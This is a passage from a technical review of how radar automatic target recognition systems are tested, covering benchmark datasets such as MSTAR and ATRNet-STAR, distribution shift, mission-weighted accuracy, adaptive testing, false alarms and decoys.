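Camus and colleagues argue that SAMPLE makes the problem too easy. Its images cover only azimuths from 10° to 80°, which leaves out the head-on and broadside views, and its makers took care to match each computer model to the actual vehicle. In an earlier study, Camus's group found that Inkawhich's approach dropped to 66% under slightly less favourable conditions. Most of the group works for the company that develops both MOCEM and Salsa, so it has an interest in showing that its own method performs better. But its point about matched models is fair, because a developer who cannot measure a vehicle usually cannot inspect it closely either.

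### Pre-training on many radar images

Pre-training on more varied radar images is another way to prepare for new conditions. In *SARATR-X-v2*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a successor to SARATR-X on about 320,000 images from 17 datasets. The network is given images with parts hidden and learns to predict a map of edges and contrasts for the hidden parts, rather than their pixels. The map covers six scales, from 3 × 3 to 35 × 35 pixels. It changes much less with speckle than the pixels do, so the network learns less of the noise.

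To test what the network had learned, Li and colleagues froze it and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using a few labelled images. The classifier scored 98.7% on MSTAR and 98.4% on ATRNet-STAR. With one labelled chip of each type, a version of the network scored 93.4% on MSTAR's standard test, compared with 71.7% for the same design trained to predict pixels. ATRNet-STAR is harder with few labels. Even with ten labelled images of each type, a version with shorter pre-training scored only 39.2% on the 50-type test, and the version that predicted pixels scored 32.9%.

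These scores are weak evidence of performance under new conditions, because the pre-training data include images from both datasets. Li and colleagues list 68,091 images from ATRNet-STAR, the same number as in the 40-type training set, which covers every scene, angle, band and polarisation. They also list 12,092 MSTAR images, of which at most 6,210 are 17° training chips or images of the test object Slicy. Li and colleagues say that they left out test images, so most of the other 5,882 or more must show the extra T-72s, the 30° and 45° views or the turned turrets. In an extended test of this network, many of the conditions meant to be new would already have appeared in its unlabelled pre-training images.

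Li and colleagues measured stability only against simulated speckle. They write that this does not establish robustness to a different sensor, a different resolution, geometric distortion or changes over time. Geometric distortion includes layover and foreshortening, which change when a test uses a different depression angle.

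## How far the protocols resemble operational distribution shift

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data met later. Each extended test produces one particular shift, usually one that the available images make possible, whereas a recogniser in service meets a mixture of common and rare conditions. How well these tests predict accuracy in use depends on which conditions the recogniser will meet and how often.

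### Accuracy as a weighted average

Accuracy in use is an average over conditions:

$$A_{\text{use}}=\sum_c w(c)\,A(c),\qquad \sum_c w(c)=1$$

Here $c$ is a complete combination of operating conditions, such as a BMP-2 with a turned turret, seen from a depression angle of 30° at the edge of a wood. The weight $w(c)$ is the share of operational images with that combination, and $A(c)$ is the recogniser's accuracy on those images.

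The standard test measures $A$ near one point, a familiar vehicle in the open at a familiar angle. The extended tests add a few more points, most of which differ from the training images in one main respect. Neither kind of test supplies $w$. For example, five factors with four settings each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Changing one factor at a time from a single baseline covers 16 of them, and testing every pair of changes would add 90. In the Lincoln Laboratory report *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, Dudgeon (1998) calls measuring, storing and modelling all the variations in combination "an onerous task indeed".

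Single-factor scores do not determine accuracy when the factors change together. Suppose a recogniser scores 99% at the baseline and 90% after any one of three changes. If the losses add up, it scores 72% after all three. If each change multiplies accuracy by the same ratio, it scores 74%. Accuracy could also fall to chance if each change spoils a different third of the features the recogniser uses, and the remaining two thirds are usually enough to identify the vehicle. Any single change would then do little harm, but all three together would leave no usable features.

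The tests do put limits on accuracy in use. If $T$ is the set of tested conditions and $u$ is the total weight of the untested ones, then

$$\sum_{c\in T}w(c)A(c)\;\le\;A_{\text{use}}\;\le\;u+\sum_{c\in T}w(c)A(c)$$

If 40% of the images in use show untested conditions, the upper and lower limits on overall accuracy are 40 percentage points apart. An extended test can therefore rule out a recogniser more easily than it can approve one. If 30% of the images were at 45° and a recogniser matched the survey's median accuracy of 74.4% on them, its overall accuracy could not exceed 92.3%, even if it classified every other image correctly.

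Every pooled test score also weights targets by how many chips of each happened to be available, and nobody chose those numbers to match a mission. That is why T-72s make up 76% of the seven-vehicle variant test.

### An invented example in which two recognisers change places

The figures in this example are invented. Recognisers P and Q have the following accuracies, and two missions contain the conditions in different proportions.

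| Condition | P | Q | Share in mission 1 | Share in mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, familiar angle | 99% | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| In the open, steep angle | 70% | 85% | 5% | 30% |
| Partly hidden, familiar angle | 60% | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| **Accuracy on mission 1** | **95.6%** | **93.5%** | | |
| **Accuracy on mission 2** | **82.5%** | **88.0%** | | |

P is better on the first mission and Q on the second. P leads by 4 points under the familiar condition and trails by 15 under each of the two difficult ones, so their overall accuracy is equal when the difficult conditions make up 4/19 of the images, or about 21%. Even with all six accuracies, a buyer would need to know the mission to choose between them.

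Suppose a third mission also includes vehicles that are both partly hidden and seen from a steep angle. This combination makes up 15% of the mission, and the first three conditions make up 50%, 20% and 15%. Those three contribute 72.5 points to P's accuracy and 75.8 to Q's, so P would be the better choice only if it beat Q by about 22 points on the combination, which nobody has measured.

### Where the accuracies and weights might come from

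Performance models can predict the missing accuracies. Ross, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *ATR performance modeling concepts*, describe models that take operating conditions as input and give the probabilities of what a recogniser will report. Such a model can estimate $A(c)$ for conditions without test images. Researchers have built many of these models, but Ross and colleagues write that they rarely fit a particular need.

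Dudgeon reviewed the methods available in 1998. Some used probability distributions for the signatures of targets and backgrounds, and others used information theory to estimate how much evidence of a target's identity remains after sensing and processing. Both usually needed simplifying assumptions, such as that sources of information are independent. A simulation can drop some of these assumptions, but Dudgeon warns that it is easy to end up running a recogniser over a large dataset instead of simulating a performance model. The resulting score may give little insight into situations outside the dataset.

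Users partly control the weight each operating condition gets in the formula. Shaya points out that fielded systems usually know the geometry of each image, so an operator can compare its depression angle with those in the reference library. In Shaya's tests on ATRNet-STAR, a network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45° but 30.0% at 60°. A planner with that library could gain about 41 percentage points by flying for a 45° view instead of a 60° one. This shifts weight to a condition with higher accuracy without changing the recogniser.

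The user has much less control over the vehicles. Worrell, Parker and Bryant start from the expectation that an operational system will meet variants of the vehicles it trained on. Earlier work on this problem had used the mean squared error between two images, which for $N$ pixels with values $x_i$ and $t_i$ is

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-t_i)^2$$

That work found that some vehicles vary enough within a type to make recognition difficult. It also found that "mixture templates", which presumably combine several variants in one reference, helped determine both the vehicle's type and its orientation. Worrell and colleagues broadened the analysis to cover extended operating conditions. The measure is weak in this role because it adds up differences in every pixel it compares. If the comparison includes the surroundings, a new patch of ground can raise the error as much as a new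 fuel drum does.

### Extensibility

The MSTAR evaluators saw early on that one accuracy figure was not enough. In *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997) wanted results to be meaningful to programme managers comparing technologies, users considering an application and developers choosing an approach. They proposed four concepts of performance (accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility) and three of cost (efficiency, scalability and synthetic trainability). The performance concepts require an evaluator to consider how the test data relate both to the training data and to the conditions that the recogniser models.

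That distinction matters for a model-based recogniser, whose models can cover conditions absent from its measured training images. Suppose the training images show only tanks with the turret forward, but the computer model includes other turret angles. A test with a turned turret is then outside the training data but inside the modelled conditions. "Extensibility" can naturally be read as performance on tests of this kind. If a wall hides half the tank and the model includes no walls, the test is outside both, and "robustness" would be a better name for what it measures.

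A network trained on measured chips has no separate model of the vehicle, so this distinction mostly disappears. Keydel and colleagues intended the extended tests to check a recogniser's predictions, so researchers who run the tests on such networks are using them for a different purpose.

### AdaptSAPS and learning during a mission

A recogniser might also improve after it enters service. In April 2003, Steve Welby of DARPA argued on a conference panel that static problems had become less relevant to the problems the military faced. The Air Force responded with AdaptSAPS, test software that Wise and colleagues describe. The software reveals the correct answer after each chip so that the recogniser can adjust before the next. This simulates feedback from human analysts, who might have information from other sources or later images.

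The recogniser classifies each chip only as containing a target or not, and reports a probability. Its training set was kept small, with 72 chips of one T-72 and 72 of plain natural ground, to leave room for improvement. The table lists six of the ten missions, each with 120 chips. "Confusers" are man-made objects that are not targets.

| Mission | Targets | Confusers | Clutter | Targets, confusers, clutter |
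|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | T-72s like those in training | none | grass, forest canopy | 40%, 0%, 60% |
| Baseline | T-72s under extended conditions | Slicy | edges, corners, large buildings, car parks | 40%, 10%, 50% |
| Target-rich | as in Baseline | Slicy | as in Baseline | 60%, 10%, 30% |
| Target-poor | as in Baseline | Slicy | as in Baseline | 30%, 10%, 60% |
| Confusers | as in Baseline | Slicy, truck, bulldozer | as in Baseline | 40%, 30%, 30% |
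| Hard | several combat types | Slicy, truck, bulldozer | small buildings, other vehicles | 40%, 30%, 30% |

The truck and bulldozer are the ZIL-131 and D7, which the standard ten-type test counts as targets.

Baseline, Target-rich and Target-poor differ only in how often each kind of chip appears, so they vary $w$ directly. Suppose a recogniser does not adapt, detects 90% of targets and wrongly accepts 20% of everything else. Its accuracy would be 84% on Baseline, 86% on Target-rich and 83% on Target-poor, but its "target" answers would be correct 75%, 87% and 66% of the time, respectively. An analyst who had learned from Baseline to expect three out of four alarms to be correct would trust too many on the Target-poor mission.

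Wise and colleagues score both the ability to separate targets from other objects and the honesty of the reported probabilities:

$$\text{MOPA}=\frac{E+(1-D)}{2}$$

MOPA measures performance of adaptation, and lower is better. $D$ is the chance that a random target receives a higher probability than a random non-target. The software finds $E$ by sorting the answers into five equal groups by reported probability and comparing each group's average probability with its true share of targets. A change in the number of targets may leave $D$ unchanged, but it makes the old probabilities wrong and raises $E$. The recogniser can correct the probabilities using the feedback it receives. The software reports MOPA for each quarter of a mission, so a user can see whether the recogniser improves as it learns.

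With 30 chips in a quarter, each of the five groups has only six. A recogniser that correctly reported a 40% chance for every chip would still have an $E$ of about 0.2 from sampling variation, compared with about 0.1 over the whole mission. Small improvements between quarters in a single run may therefore reflect only sampling variation. Longer missions would reduce this variation, and Wise and colleagues write that work with thousands of images is also of interest.

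AdaptSAPS is closer to a real deployment than the usual protocols in how it treats time, confusers and changing frequencies, but it is easier than a deployment in other ways. It leaves out depression angles above 17°, which removes all the articulated vehicles. Its feedback is always right and immediate, while real analysts make mistakes, take time and probably examine only some of the images. Wise and colleagues acknowledge the perfect feedback and suggest modelling human error in a later version. Many of the users who replied to their questionnaire were still experimenting and had no real conclusions, so there was little early evidence on how much adaptation would help.

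### The ground around the vehicle

Networks clearly score higher when training and test images share the same ground. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues found accuracy on MSTAR falls to 50–60% when the test vehicles have different clutter around them. ATRNet-STAR's standard split has the same weakness, since Shaya's network scored 63.3% on it with the vehicles blanked out. On new scenes, the ground lowered the network's accuracy, which rose from 22.8% to 30.8% when everything except the vehicle and its immediate surroundings was hidden.

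### Vehicles missing from the library

MSTAR protocols usually train the recogniser on every target type in the test set. A fielded library will lack some types and will have others at only some angles. When Jones and Bhanu's recogniser had no model of the BRDM-2 and no rejection threshold, it labelled every BRDM-2 a T-72.

Shaya tested the less extreme case, in which a type is in the library but not at the angle of the test image. The networks classified chips into the 40 types of ATRNet-STAR. Thirty types had 115 training chips at each of two angles, A and B. The other ten had all 230 of their training chips at angle A. Shaya tested the networks at angle B and repeated the experiment with different groups of ten until every type had gone without angle B training chips once. For comparison, Shaya trained other networks on all 40 types at angle A only.

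| Angle A → angle B | No type has chips at B | Ten missing types, when the other 30 have chips at B | The other 30 types | Chips of missing types given one of the 30 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Filling most of the library made recognition of the missing types worse. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the look of an image at angle B as evidence for the 30 types it has seen there. The wrong answers support this explanation. In the last row, 91% of the answers for missing types were wrong, and 98% of those named one of the other 30 types. If the wrong answers were random, 77% would. In the first row, 84% of the wrong answers named one of the 30 types, so the bias towards them is much weaker when the angles are close.

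If all 40 types were equally common, overall accuracy in the last row would be about 54%. If the ten missing types made up only 5% of the vehicles, it would be about 66%, and a user who saw only this average might never notice that the recogniser fails on nearly all of them.

Shaya suggests calculating, for each possible answer, how far the image's depression angle is from the nearest library entry, and sending the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would catch many of the errors in the table without affecting the network. It cannot help with a type that is absent from the library at every angle, because the recogniser has no entry for that type from which to measure a gap. Shaya also describes the errors as confident, but the experiment reports label counts without confidence values, so it does not show how many errors a rejection threshold would have caught.

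Rejecting unfamiliar objects is difficult partly because nobody can list them all. Dudgeon notes that a developer may not know enough about a confusing object to model it. The three confusers in AdaptSAPS (one truck, one bulldozer and one test object) represent little of the variety of tractors, lorries and farm machinery near a real road.

### How common each type is

A change in class frequencies can alter how often a given answer is correct, even when accuracy for each type stays the same. Wang and colleagues' network mistook 31 of 857 BMP-2 chips (3.6%) for a T-72. The seven-vehicle test has about three T-72 chips for every BMP-2 chip, so only about 1% of the chips the network labelled "T-72" were BMP-2s. With ten BMP-2s for every T-72 and the same error rates, the figure would be about 27%.

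This conclusion follows from arithmetic and requires no new images, but it assumes that the error rates carry over to the new mission. A researcher can do the same arithmetic with any published confusion matrix that gives errors by type, weighting the rows to match the expected mixture, but cannot do it with a single accuracy figure.

### Errors before and during detection

The usual protocols start with a pre-cut chip. Dudgeon describes a complete system's performance by its probability of detection, false-alarm rate and confusion matrix. Zhou and colleagues also include a high detection rate with few false alarms in their definition of accuracy. MSTAR classification papers, however, generally report only a measure derived from the confusion matrix.

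Vehicles missed before classification reduce the system's final score proportionally. If a pre-screener detects 90% of vehicles, the next stage keeps 95% of those, and the classifier correctly identifies 99% of the vehicles kept, the system correctly identifies 84.6% of all vehicles.

False alarms can do more damage. In Wise and colleagues' 100 clutter scenes, a pre-screener flagged 1,160 chips as possible targets. A ten-type classifier that cannot reject chips would assign a vehicle type to every one. If each scene also contained one real vehicle and the classifier always identified it correctly, only 100 of its 1,260 answers (8%) would be right. If an intermediate stage removed 99% of the false alarms and kept all the vehicles, that share would rise to about 90%. Performance in use would then depend more on that stage than on the last percentage point of the classifier's accuracy.

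Dudgeon also mentions vehicles that are moving when the radar images them, while the MSTAR chips show parked ones. SAR works out position along the flight path from changes in phase, and a vehicle's motion also changes the phase. A radar on an aircraft flying at 100 m/s would show a vehicle 5 km away about 50 m from its true position if the vehicle approached at 1 m/s. Faster or less steady motion also smears the image. The chip could then be off-centre, show the wrong surroundings and have blurred scattering centres, all at once.

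### A different radar

Both MSTAR collections used the same Sandia sensor, so researchers cannot use the public chips to test how a recogniser would handle images from another sensor. Zhou and colleagues include unfamiliar sensors, with different frequency bands or resolutions, among the conditions a recogniser should be able to handle.

The best evidence on changing the sensor comes from ATRNet-STAR, where a new band or polarisation reduced accuracy much less than a new scene or viewing direction. But the same drone collected all of these measurements, and most of the test images had close counterparts in the training set. Replacing the whole radar would also change the noise, resolution and image-formation software. It would probably change the usual flight height and depression angle too, since armed forces fly different radars on different aircraft. The ATRNet-STAR result is therefore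 good evidence about changes of band or polarisation, but weak evidence about a change from one operational radar to another.

### Camouflage and decoys

An opponent can choose the operating conditions. Dudgeon cites camouflage netting that scatters radar waves as one way to alter a signature deliberately, and notes that some configuration changes may also be intentional. Zhou and colleagues add electronic jamming and small alterations designed to make a neural network fail.

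The weights in the formula then depend on the recogniser, because an opponent who learns that it fails on vehicles under trees will park there more often. If $O$ is the set of conditions that the opponent can create, a cautious buyer would look at the worst of them:

$$A_{\text{worst}}=\min_{c\in O}A(c)$$

In the invented example, if the opponent could hide vehicles but not choose the radar's angle, this would be 60% for P and 75% for Q. Q would be the safer choice even if almost all the vehicles seen so far on the mission had been in the open.

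Effective deception is physically plausible. At the MSTAR wavelength, three triangular metal plates that meet at right angles along 30 cm edges return about as strong an echo as a metal sphere nearly 7 m across. A decoy can therefore have very bright scattering centres without the weight or cost of a tank, although copying a tank's whole signature from every direction would be much harder.

Wise and colleagues' inventory lists fuel drums, reactive armour and moved parts, but no camouflage nets or decoys, so it provides no direct measurement of how much nets or decoys would reduce accuracy. Researchers could blank out bright spots in existing chips or add new ones, but these edits would have the same problem as simulated occlusion, since a net changes the echoes from the parts it covers and adds its own.

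### Diagnosis and readiness

Controlled tests that change one factor are still worth running. If a recogniser scored 60% on a realistic mixture of new vehicles, steep angles and woodland, its designer would not know what to fix. Testing each factor separately can point to the cause, and another laboratory can repeat the test on the same chips. For example, Shaya's matched experiments on depression angle showed that recognition was worse when the training angle was further from the test angle, an effect that a mixed test would probably have hidden.

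The MSTAR tests do not always isolate the factor they are named for. Wise and colleagues' inventory appears to list the image chips of vehicles with moved parts under a different scene from the ordinary chips of the same vehicles at the same depression angles. If so, a test of a turned turret also changes the ground, and the designer might blame the turret for an error that the ground caused.

Critics object more to what people infer from the tests than to the tests themselves. Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 against extrapolating from MSTAR results to real conditions. Some researchers still make ambitious claims for simple alterations. Fu and colleagues, for example, add white Gaussian noise to MSTAR images "to simulate real-world scenarios", although the noisy images show the same vehicles, at the same angles, as the standard test. The experiment measures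 sensitivity to noise but covers very little of the variation in a real scenario. Zhou and colleagues, who reviewed about 260 contributions to the field, write that deployment in operational environments remains challenging.

Dudgeon considered detection generally solvable when the targets have known signatures, the background is statistically uniform, the contrast is adequate, and the resolution places at least about 50 to 100 pixels on the target. Naming the target's type also requires significant differences between the signatures and a sensor good enough to pick them up. He wrote that recognisers do less well when signatures vary a good deal or when the background is uneven and full of other man-made objects. The standard test is relatively easy by these criteria, since it shows known vehicles in the open with a few hundred pixels on each.

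Military organisations have treated evaluation as a problem in its own right, and the MSTAR evaluations that Ross and Mossing describe were only one example. Pierson and Ross (2000), in *Atomatic* [sic] *target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory*, called evaluating a system as important as designing it. A US defence official commissioned Merle and colleagues' guidelines for test packages in November 2000. A NATO task group then brought together specialists from more than ten countries and organisations to evaluate various classifiers on radar images (Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues, 2008, *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar*). Schumacher and Pierson were among the report's authors. This work is evidence that people close to military programmes did not regard the public MSTAR score as sufficient, but it does not show how accurately any fielded system performs.

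Dudgeon recommended a standard set of nested problems of increasing complexity, along with more representative data and better descriptions of backgrounds and confusing objects. The easiest problem could be the present standard test. Later problems could add a new vehicle, then new ground, then a steep angle, keeping the earlier changes each time. A developer could still diagnose the effect of each added change, and the last problem would measure accuracy under several changes together. Weighting the results by how often each condition occurs would require other data, such as records of the angles, terrain and vehicles that radar crews encounter.
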